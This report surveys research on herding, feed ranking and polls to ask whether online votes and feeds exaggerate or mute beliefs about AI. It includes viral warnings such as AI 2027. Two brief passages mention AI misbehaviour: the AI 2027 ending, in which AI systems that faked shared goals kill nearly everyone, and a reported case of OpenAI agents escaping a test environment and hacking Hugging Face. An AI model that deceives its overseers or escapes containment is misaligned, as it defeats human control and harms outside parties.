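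Herding also depended on the topic. Upvotes attracted more upvotes on stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not on stories about economics, information technology, general news or "fun". The result for information technology would be a poor guide to herding in today's discussions of AI, because a story about AI and jobs could as easily appear under business or politics.

The published summaries omit the size of the effect for each topic, and a category with no detected effect may simply have had fewer comments.

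Glenski and Weninger ran the same kind of test on Reddit itself. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. The vote came after a delay of up to an hour. A second program did this to the newest comment on whichever post was at the top of Reddit's "rising" list. Four days later the programs recorded the final scores, and Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own votes. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

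| One random vote | Average final score | Chance of a very high score |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | up 11.02% | up 24.6% |
| Downvote on a post | down 5.15% | no clear change |
| Upvote on a comment | no significant change | very little change |
| Downvote on a comment | down 37.4% | down 46.6% |

For posts, a very high score means at least 2,000. Few posts reach that score, so the 24.6% is less certain than the averages. The averages depend heavily on a small number of high-scoring posts, but both effects on posts remained when Glenski and Weninger dropped the top 1% of posts and repeated the comparison.

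*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports that an early upvote left the median final score unchanged at 2, while an early downvote lowered it to 1. Most of the benefit of an early upvote therefore went to posts that were already capable of attracting many votes. A dramatic prediction with wide appeal might be one of them, but a dull one would probably score low with or without the extra vote.

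The effects were also detected in only some subreddits. Among the 500 subreddits with the most posts in the experiment, 22% showed a detectable effect of upvotes, 21.6% showed one for downvotes, and only 5.4% showed both. Many of the failures to detect an effect must come from small samples, since 93,019 posts spread over 500 subreddits is fewer than 190 each on average.

*Good Question!* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that planted upvotes on randomly chosen questions at a site where users earn points for their contributions. Four weeks later, the upvoted questions had gained no more votes from other users than the rest. A second planted vote did, however, raise views by about 5%.

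Early comments can also increase engagement. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a Facebook experiment that showed people the same posts with either two existing comments or none. The comments raised later engagement by 13% in relative terms but only 0.065 percentage points in absolute terms, or about one extra response for every 1,500 people.

### Why the downvote results differ

Muchnik and colleagues found that users offset the effect of a false downvote, but on Reddit the effect lasted. The most likely reason is that the two sites order comments differently. According to Glenski and Weninger, the site Muchnik and colleagues studied listed comments by recency, so other people could still see a downvoted comment and correct its score. Reddit orders comments by votes, so in a busy thread one downvote may push a new comment out of the 200 that readers see by default.

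This would also explain why upvotes did so little for Reddit comments. The program chose new comments on rising posts, and most of these were probably already visible. An upvote could only make them somewhat more prominent, but a downvote could hide them. Glenski and Weninger didn't record where each comment appeared, so they couldn't check this.

Friendship may also have contributed. The first site let users mark each other as friends or enemies, and herding varied with that relationship. Watts thought friends were undoing unfair downvotes. But Reddit users mostly deal with strangers. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

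To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary the ranking rule on a single site while planting votes. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) comes fairly close. It moved the same r/popular posts to different ranks and showed or hid their vote and comment counts, but it studied what people clicked on and how they judged the posts, not how scores grew.

### When a false lead fades

Van de Rijt offers a test of whether an undeserved lead will last. If 80% of people so far have chosen the worse of two options, its share will fall unless at least 80% of the next people also choose it. The lead therefore lasts only if earlier choices influence later ones strongly enough to reproduce it in full.

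In his example, only 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked it. If later people go halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. That is far more than 15% but far less than 95%, so the worse option's lead shrinks, the next group feels less pressure to choose it, and the better option eventually wins.

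Past experiments fit this pattern. In Solomon Asch's studies, people heard a group unanimously give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and 37% of their own answers matched it. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%. Goeree and colleagues tested the cascade model in the laboratory and found that people gave their own evidence more weight than they should under the model. When about 90% of earlier players had chosen wrongly, 77% of the next players did, so the error shrank instead of becoming permanent.

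Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see the correction finish. In total, 5,068 online workers made seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, songs, film stars running for president and ideas for helping the environment. Among participants who saw no popularity counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option. Other participants saw counts that gave this option a false lead of about 93%. The first 100 people to see these counts chose it about half the time. Later participants turned against it, and the option preferred without counts ended up with a majority in all seven cases.

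Self-correction sometimes failed when popularity also controlled what people could see. In another version of the experiment, participants saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, so they had no choice if both had picked the same one. The worse option kept its majority in two of the seven cases, the presidential candidates and the environmental ideas. These two look most like public debates about AI, but each was run only once, so that may be a coincidence.

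Reddit is somewhere between the two versions. Readers can find unpopular posts by scrolling down or sorting by new, but most never look for them. Van de Rijt expects lists sorted by popularity to correct themselves in most cases, because neighboring items get nearly equal attention and a better one can climb one place at a time. This seems plausible for posts that already have an audience, but much less so for the many submissions that never get a second vote.

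Correction also takes time. If people give equal weight to the crowd's choices and their own preferences, as in the example above, the excess support for the worse option halves only each time the total number of choices quadruples. Starting from 100 early choices, the worse option would keep its overall majority until roughly 420 more people had chosen. A song can stay available long enough for those later choices, but a post about this morning's AI news may leave the front page first, after many people have already read it.

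Van de Rijt defines the "better" option as the one most people would choose independently, whether or not it is true. Self-correction therefore protects a crowd from an unlucky start but not from its own biases. If most readers would wrongly believe an AI prediction without seeing any votes, self-correction would bring them back to the same mistake.

### No test with AI predictions

None of these experiments singled out predictions about AI, and no published experiment seems to have planted random votes on them. Some of the Reddit posts from 2013 may have been about AI, but Glenski and Weninger didn't analyze them separately. The closest evidence points in opposite directions: there was no effect for information technology stories on one site, but there was lock-in on environmental ideas in van de Rijt's restricted version. Researchers have also placed random trades in prediction markets,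 where the price partly serves as a score.

AI predictions may be more vulnerable to herding than songs are. Anyone can tell within a minute whether they like a song, and that private judgment pulled the Music Lab charts back towards quality. Few readers have comparable evidence about whether AI will eliminate half of office jobs by 2030, so they have less basis for disagreeing with the score. But many people already have firm opinions about AI, which makes them less prone to herding, whether or not those opinions are correct.

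Simulated readers can't yet supply the missing evidence. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the early-vote effect by having a language model play 12 readers in turn. The comment they judged, about longer library hours during exams, began with a score of +1, 0 or −1. All 12 upvoted it whatever its starting score, even though the model had the knowledge that an early upvote tends to attract more.

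## Whether votes and feeds favour dramatic claims about AI

A lucky early vote can help any post, so voting pushes beliefs about AI in one direction only if some kinds of claims gain more from it than others. The exaggeration view is right only if votes and feeds favor alarm and wonder, and the muting view only if they favor mockery and reassurance. Most of the good evidence on what people click, like and reply to comes from news and politics. Studies of AI posts mainly describe what is popular, which doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

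### Negative headlines and frightening ones

Editors at Upworthy, a website that became famous for clickbait, wrote several headlines for each story and tested them by showing them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these trials, in which 53,699 headlines received more than 205 million views. Each trial compared headlines for a single story, so the appeal of the topic can't explain the results.

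In a headline of average length, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word, such as "love" or "beautiful", lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word added roughly 3 clicks per 10,000 views. Other differences in wording could matter far more. Four headlines for the same story all contained a negative word, but their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%.

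Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, and words associated with anger had no clear effect, though Robertson and colleagues had predicted that both would increase clicks. A headline predicting that AI will kill everyone is both negative and frightening, so we can't tell from the trials whether its wording would gain or lose clicks.

Clicking is private, however, whereas earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing, which other people can see. Someone might share a frightening prediction to warn friends or to show which side they are on, even if they wouldn't click on it themselves. Voting on Reddit falls in between, because a vote affects what others see but is anonymous.

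### What Twitter's ranking added

Click rates show what people respond to, but not how a feed uses those responses. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-driven feed and, at the same time, the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order.

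The comparison with the newest-first list tests for amplification while accounting for people's own choices, since someone who follows angry accounts will see anger in both lists.

Tweets in the engagement-driven feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile on a bell curve. Anxiety and sadness increased about half as much, by 0.23 and 0.22 standard deviations. Among political tweets, anger increased by 0.75 standard deviations.

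The feed therefore favored anger more than worry. If the same held for posts about AI, the ranking would boost a furious post about stolen artwork more than a calm warning about extinction. That fits Cuban's complaint about hostility to AI better than it fits the claim that feeds spread dramatic predictions, although angry posts can also make predictions.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-driven feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by these answers. The re-ranked tweets expressed less anger, anxiety and sadness. They were also less hostile, but mainly because the new ranking left out tweets from the reader's political opponents.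 Attacks on those opponents remained about as common. Letting people choose what they see about AI might similarly make their feeds calmer but expose them to fewer challenges to their existing views.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit captured each feed only at particular moments. A feed that rewards anger for years may also lead people to write angrier posts, which would then appear in the newest-first list too. If so, the comparison understates the ranking's effect.

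The gap between what people engage with and what they want may arise partly because they often reply to things they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or the security of society. Posts from the accounts people followed generally matched their own values (average correlation 0.30). But the posts that X's "For You" feed favored from those accounts tended to express values the user cared about less (correlation −0.15). A replication found the mismatch again for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

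Likes and reposts fit people's stated values fairly well, but replies fit them much less well. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 2% chance of a reply counts as much as a 54% chance of a like. A prediction about AI that many readers find absurd could therefore do well because they reply to say so. This explanation is plausible but untested. The data on participants' own likes, reposts and replies also came from only 149 people.

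### Where bad news loses

Negative posts don't always get more engagement. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in six countries from January 2020 to April 2024. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, but shares did not differ significantly overall.

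This result and Upworthy's can both be true, though they seem opposed, because Talaga and colleagues compared posts about different stories, while Upworthy compared headlines for the same story. People may respond more to a sports victory than to a flood, and still be more likely to click on the flood story if its headline is bleak. Facebook may also have shown the negative posts to fewer people, which we can't tell from reaction counts alone. Feeds can also only rank what people post, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that readers favor negative articles when they choose which links to post.

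For predictions about AI, it may matter more whether the writer sounds certain. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin, 2025) examined 51,680 political videos. After adjusting for views, creator, posting time and other factors, it found that videos with rude or disrespectful language had 2.3% more likes, comments and shares, while videos with hedges such as "perhaps" or "it seems" had 1.6% fewer. A typical partisan video had about 700 of these interactions, so hedging was associated with about 11 fewer. This difference is small, and hedging may not be the cause, because people who hedge may also choose drier subjects.

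On Reddit, hostile comments seem to help a post about as much as friendly ones do. Chan and colleagues labeled comments on r/popular posts as "undesired" if software judged them toxic or if someone, presumably a moderator, had removed them. Nearly a fifth of the comments on a typical post were undesired. Among otherwise similar posts, those with a higher proportion of undesired comments were no more likely to climb. The exception was in the top 10, where a post's odds of staying were about 13% higher when at least 31% of its recent comments were undesired. There was no such effect for the top 25 or top 50.

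A bitter argument under an AI prediction should therefore raise its ranking about as much as a friendly discussion with the same number of comments. But dramatic predictions may attract more comments of every kind, which would help them rank higher. Chan and colleagues didn't compare dramatic posts with cautious ones.

### AI videos on TikTok and YouTube

Hall's *Memes > Doom* covers about 25,000 videos posted in 2026, with more than 2 billion total views. Hall and his collaborators searched TikTok and YouTube for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI, transcribed the videos, and used language models to sort them by stance and topic. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos that resisted it by about 3 to 1. The table gives each topic's share within its group, weighted by views. The published shares don't add up to 100%.

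| Videos embracing AI | Share | Videos resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centers | 6% |

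Existential risk here means the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. If the 3-to-1 ratio holds for views as well as for numbers of videos, existential risk received about 2% of all views in the study, and scientific breakthroughs received less than 1%. These figures fit the small-effect view much better than the idea that ordinary feeds are full of claims about AI catastrophes and breakthroughs.

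The 3-to-1 ratio is less reliable than it looks, because Hall could only find videos that matched the chosen keywords, and a different list might have produced a different balance. Language models classified each video's stance using thresholds that Hall's team set by checking samples by hand. Hall calls sentiment "a crude object" and prefers the labels "adopters" and "resisters" to "positive" and "negative".

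The memes cause the biggest problem. An AI-generated clip of dancing pandas counts as embracing AI, though its maker may have no opinion about AI and its viewers may find the clip irritating. Without the memes, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1, again assuming that it holds for views. One of Hall's readers suggested separating whether people use AI to make videos from what they think of it. Another objected that views don't show approval either.

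A video's topic also doesn't show how dramatic its claims are. One TikTok video in the energy category warned that the water bottle on your desk won't exist in a couple of years because AI is draining fresh water. That is a more extreme prediction than many about extinction. Job-loss videos range from one person's account of being replaced to the claim that "our generation is cooked". To count dramatic predictions, someone would have to label each video by the size of the change it predicts, when it says the change will happen, and how certain it claims to be.

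Hall didn't compare views with a neutral baseline, which is the biggest limitation for measuring amplification. Suppose existential risk accounts for 2% of views. If it also accounts for 2% of uploads, its videos get an average number of views. If it accounts for only 0.5% of uploads, they get four times the average, even though the topic's share of total views is still small. Even then, famous speakers might explain the difference rather than the ranking. Hall notes that many of the most popular videos on existential risk feature well-known figures such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

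### Why a burst of posts isn't proof of herding

When thousands of people suddenly post about the same AI story, they may be copying each other, or they may have read the same news. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tried to separate the two explanations on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They studied reactions to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. Wider public attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in one day.

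Huynh and colleagues identified members of 17 communities, recorded who followed whom, and searched their posts for "deepseek" or "deep seek". Their model has two routes by which someone can start posting about the topic. In simplified form:

$$\text{rate of starting to post} = \beta \times (\text{followed accounts now posting about it}) + \mu$$

Here β measures the influence of each followed account that is already discussing the topic, and μ measures all other influences, such as news coverage. The estimate of μ during the event is based only on people who followed nobody in their group who was already discussing DeepSeek.

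A burst can happen even when β is zero. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people normally starts posting about a company in any given hour, and big news makes that 100 times as likely for a day. The hourly chance becomes 1 in 100, and the proportion who have posted by the end of the day is

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 21\%$$

On an ordinary day it would be about 0.24%. A graph of these posts would spike, even though nobody had reacted to anyone else.

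The table shows results for six of the Bluesky communities. The last column gives an estimate of how strongly discussion spread through follows at its peak. Discussion can grow through the network alone if this number is above 1, but dies out if it is below 1 unless outside news keeps it going.

| Community | Members who posted about DeepSeek | Increase in direct response (μ) | Spread through follows |
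|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI activists | 19.8% | 112-fold | 1.81 |
| Anti-AI activists | 16.0% | 110-fold | 1.08 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19-fold | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78-fold | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342-fold | 1.03 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76-fold | 0.74 |

The pro-AI and anti-AI activists responded almost equally strongly to the news itself, but discussion then spread further among the pro-AI group. It peaked there about three days after January 27, compared with a day and a half for the anti-AI group. Economists' direct response to the news jumped much more, but discussion spread little among them through follows. The size of a group's initial reaction was therefore a poor guide to how much its members influenced each other.

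In a test on a different subject, almost all of the engineering community's posts about the June 2025 "No Kings" political rally appeared on one day. The direct response rose 210-fold, but there was almost no sign of contagion, as spread through follows soon fell to 0.001.

The model can't isolate the effect of feeds because it treats exposure through Bluesky's algorithmic feeds as an outside influence, in the same category as newspaper coverage. If a feed had pushed popular DeepSeek posts to people who followed none of the posters, the model would have counted those people's reactions as a direct response to the news. It also wrongly attributes reactions to the January 20 technical release to the network, because they came before the window it allows for outside news. Huynh and colleagues report no margins of error for the spread estimates, and their method of finding communities favors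 prominent accounts.

Even when an opinion really does spread through follows, the cause isn't necessarily herding. Someone may learn about R1 from a friend's post, read the technical report, and reach an independent conclusion. In the model, that looks the same as repeating the friend's opinion. To find herding, researchers would need to compare people who saw both the news and other people's reactions with similar people who saw only the news, to see whether the reactions changed what they thought.

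### Scores on AI posts

There is little data on votes for AI posts. Dubach (2026), in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, analyzed 32,000 Hacker News posts on all subjects. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for posts overall. If 65% of posts are negative, the rest must average only about 14 points, so the gap between negative and other posts would be much larger than those two averages suggest. However, the 65% and the averages may not describe exactly the same posts. A small fraction of posts also gets most of the points, so a few high-scoring posts could shift either average.

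"Negative" on Hacker News mostly means criticism of technology, complaints about the industry and skepticism toward announcements. Both a warning that AI will destroy millions of jobs and a post ridiculing that warning could count as negative, so the result supports the muting view as much as the exaggeration view. Dubach also suspects that controversial subjects attract both negative wording and attention, in which case the wording may explain only part of the attention.

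*Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) examines Hacker News stories about AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Positive reactions outnumbered negative ones, but the overall attitude was close to neutral. Some of the strongest reactions came from users who had already tried a project and liked it. Readers can't try out a prediction about 2030, so they might respond to one very differently.

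A high score on Reddit shows approval, which may have little to do with accuracy. *The Language of Approval* (2025) makes this distinction and counts a post as highly upvoted if its score is in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. This standard is sensible for AI posts too, because a score of 500 might be ordinary in a huge technology forum and exceptional in a small one. Comparing raw scores would confuse a claim's appeal with the size of its audience.

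Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, describe the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still "relatively small", but better data may be coming. UC Davis reports that one of its sociologists, Tina Law, is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025, including viewers' comments. Law plans to study whom the videos present as experts and how viewers respond to them, but so far she has only preliminary observations.

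### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies isolates the effect of dramatic wording on the score of an AI prediction. Comparing existing posts wouldn't isolate it either, because dramatic posts also differ from others in subject, author and timing. A researcher's warning may get more votes because the researcher is famous, and a post about a new model may get more votes because it appeared on release day.

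An experiment could start with pairs of posts that make the same claim. Both might give a 10% chance that AI will eliminate half of all junior programming jobs by 2030, but one would state this plainly while the other called it a coming bloodbath. Other pairs would keep the wording plain and change the claim, for example by raising the chance from 10% to 50%. This would show whether people vote for vivid language or bigger predictions. Testing the muting view would also require hopeful and dismissive posts.

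To keep the authors' reputations equal, the posts would need to come from accounts with similar ages and karma, or appear without names. Each reader would see the posts in a random order with no scores, so that position and earlier votes could not influence the result. In a second stage, new readers would see the posts ranked by votes. Comparing the views each post got in the two stages would measure amplification directly.

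The experiment would have to be large if the effect is small. At Upworthy's average click rate, a standard test would need about 2 million views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3% increase in clicks. For a 25% increase, about 20,000 views of each would be enough. A mock news site could get 20,000 views per version, but getting 2 million would probably require help from a major platform. Repeating the test in several communities would also help, since a headline that does well on TikTok might do badly on a forum whose regulars expect careful arguments.

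## Four viral AI warnings and what followed them

Click rates and feed audits show what people respond to, but not whether they believe it. One way to look for changes in belief is to examine what happened after warnings went viral. At least four did between April 2025 and September 2026: the scenario *AI 2027*, an essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, a fictional memo from the investment newsletter Citrini Research, and the thread in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. People weren't randomly assigned to see these warnings, so whatever followed may have had other causes. Controlled experiments handle that problem better, but they can't easily reproduce the endorsements, rebuttals and news coverage that a viral warning attracts.

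### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company that uses AI to write code and then to do AI research, so that each new model arrives faster than the last. By the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AI systems that had only pretended to share human goals kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

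Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that their own median dates were somewhat later than those in the story, which readers who knew only the title would have missed.

The scenario spread over months through podcasts, newspaper articles and video retellings. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended it, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. In June 2025, a blogger called titotal published the most detailed rebuttal, arguing that the forecasting model behind the dates would predict a sudden takeoff almost regardless of the data fed into it. Kokotajlo's group accepted some of the corrections.

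This case is the hardest of the four to connect to votes or feeds. Much of its audience came through interviewers and video makers who chose to discuss it. Attention also built slowly, so there is no single day on which to look for a change in opinion.

### Two essays in February 2026

In "Something Big Is Happening", Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, compared the moment to February 2020, when few people realized what Covid was about to do. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job, and that other office workers should expect the same within a few years. He advised them to practice with the best models and build up savings. The essay drew tens of millions of views on X within days. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, said he strongly agreed with it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, objected that Shumer gave no data showing that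 AI could reliably build complex software without errors.

Readers could check part of this warning by giving a current model some of their own work, but they couldn't check the dramatic part, the forecast about everyone else's jobs.

Later that month Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", the scenario of mass white-collar unemployment whose economics Tyler Cowen criticized. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has passed 10% and stocks have crashed. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by cutting costs with more AI. Citrini labeled it a scenario, not a prediction.

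The Citrini memo came out on a Sunday. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 fell 1%, and many headlines blamed the memo. But President Trump had announced over the weekend that he would raise a new global tariff, which would have given investors a good reason to sell stocks even without the memo. Falls of this size also happen many times in a typical year.

The best evidence that the memo mattered is that several companies it named as victims of AI, including DoorDash and American Express, fell much further than the market as a whole. Tariffs don't explain that difference very well. The comparison is still imperfect, because AI news unrelated to Citrini also moved stocks that day. IBM had one of the day's worst losses, about 13%, after Anthropic announced that its AI could help modernize the old programming language that many IBM customers use.

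Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. It pointed out that job postings for software engineers were rising, and argued that the cost of computing power would limit how quickly companies could replace people. The S&P 500 had already regained part of its loss on Tuesday. Both the fall and the recovery are weak evidence of what the public believed. Traders can herd without changing their beliefs about AI, since one who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell if others seem likely to panic.

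### Opinion from April 2025 to March 2026

Two pollsters asked the same questions before and after both February essays. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) released its first results about two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, before most of the scenario's audience had found it. YouGov's later figure comes from YouGov (2026), and its earlier one comes from previous surveys.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
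|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 21%, April 2025 | 30%, March 2026 |
| Workers concerned that AI may cost them their job, hours or pay (YouGov) | 34%, August 2024 | 36%, March–April 2026 |

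Americans became more pessimistic on Quinnipiac's questions. The share expecting more harm than good from AI rose 11 points, partly because people made up their minds. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Warnings could produce roughly this pattern if they reached people who hadn't thought much about AI, but so could those people trying AI and disliking it. Over the same period, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%.

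The last two rows show different trends. Quinnipiac found workers much more worried about their own jobs, but YouGov's figure has barely moved since July 2023, when it was 35%. YouGov interviewed only about 500 workers in 2026, so it could have missed a small rise, but probably not one of nine points. The questions' wording may explain some of the gap. A worker may suspect that their job will become obsolete one day without expecting to lose hours or pay.

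Both pollsters found that people were much more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 41% of workers expected it to do so in their own industry. This gap fits the idea that media matter most where people lack experience, since people know their own workplace firsthand but can read about the national job market in a viral essay. But YouGov has found the same gap between personal and national outlooks on many other subjects, so viral essays aren't needed to explain it.

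### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon posted seven messages on X on September 8, 2026. He claimed that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that executives spoke more cautiously to the press than in private, and suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

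*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the first post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of September 10. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog about AI, puts the count at 169 million on September 13. Nearly 90% of those views came in the first two days, so a careful rebuttal that took three days to write would have missed most of the audience, even if every later reader had seen it.

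The early rebuttals were mostly about missing evidence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of vagueness and of spreading fear. Forlini similarly complained that Coxon gave no documents, specific incidents of negligence or project that regulators could shut down. Others questioned how well he knew Anthropic. paddo notes that Coxon had joined only in July and worked on training models rather than on safety.

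But people inside the company supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believed. Hubinger himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

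This makes it hard to use Coxon as an example of a crowd promoting an exaggeration. His main claim was about what AI developers believe, and his colleagues, who were in a position to know, publicly agreed with him even though it reflected badly on their employer. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the developers are right about the danger, because they work together and read the same research, so their estimates are not independent. Hubinger's figure also covers a longer period than Coxon's, and a 10% chance by 2036 could be consistent with a much smaller chance by 2030.

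Amodei also rejected the remedy. In his September 12 essay, he called for a slowdown but wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Readers who heard only that the chief executive agreed with Coxon would have misunderstood his proposal.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the episode as a preference cascade, in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves discover that others share it and start saying it openly. This is close to the reverse of the reputational cascade that Kuran and Sunstein described, because the earlier silence was misleading, not the later agreement. If Mowshowitz is right, the rush of agreement after September 8 revealed beliefs that people inside the companies already held, though outsiders may have been learning about them for the first time.

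### Why Coxon and not earlier insiders

Other safety-minded employees had resigned with public warnings before Coxon. paddo compares his thread with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Leike's thread got about 6 million views, one twenty-eighth as many as Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, the same month as the Shumer and Citrini essays, and his warning got about 1 million views.

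paddo thinks the replies from Anthropic staff made the difference. Forlini also thinks they helped, along with Coxon's confident tone, but adds that the public was already on edge. OpenAI had recently revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Worries about jobs and data centers were growing too. With only three resignations to compare, there is no way to tell which of these explanations matters most, or how much was luck. Luck mattered a great deal for most of the songs in the Music Lab experiment.

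Even Sharma's million views was a large audience. Most warnings about AI get a few hundred views and never appear in an article about viral posts, so lists of famous cases, including this one, are a poor guide to which posts feeds promote. As with the videos Hall studied, measuring that would require knowing how many similar posts failed. All four cases are also warnings, so they can't show whether mockery or reassurance would have done as well.

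Views are also weak evidence of how many people read a post, because X counts one whenever the post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and can count the same person more than once. Coxon's first post had 790,000 likes, or about one for every 214 views, and 164,000 reposts, or about one for every 1,030. Only a tiny fraction of views therefore came with any visible sign of approval, but these ratios don't show how many people read the post, since some who read all of it surely neither liked nor reposted it.

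Many people must also have learned about the thread elsewhere. Coxon gave interviews to major news organizations on the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared. paddo reads this timing as an ordinary press embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time. News coverage therefore began before X's users had reacted, so we can't attribute everything that followed to the feed.

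### Polls after September 8

Within ten days there were headlines about a frightened public. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Public First poll of 2,064 adults, conducted for Politico on September 13–15. Of those polled, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. About half thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

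*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers the same poll. The word "now" implies a change, but neither article gives an earlier result for the same question. "Terrified" is also too strong a word for the people who chose "moderate", and there is no majority without them.

The September poll can't be compared with an earlier one to tell whether fear rose or fell after the thread, because the questions were different. In the earlier poll, which YouGov (2026) conducted from May 29 to June 1, 22% agreed that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. That statement leaves no room for doubt about the outcome, whereas the 63% includes people who see only a moderate risk. The closest answer in the September poll is "almost certain", which 17% chose. Fear can therefore appear to have tripled or fallen slightly, depending on which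 answers someone compares.

Quinnipiac's March and September polls are the best match in both pollster and wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. If Coxon's thread and the other September warnings had made people much gloomier about AI in general, this number should have risen. But people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm from AI in their daily lives. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but the release gives no earlier figure.

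Questions about the speed of AI development also suggest little overall change, although different pollsters asked them.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | AI is moving too fast | Too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February 17–23 | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 8% |

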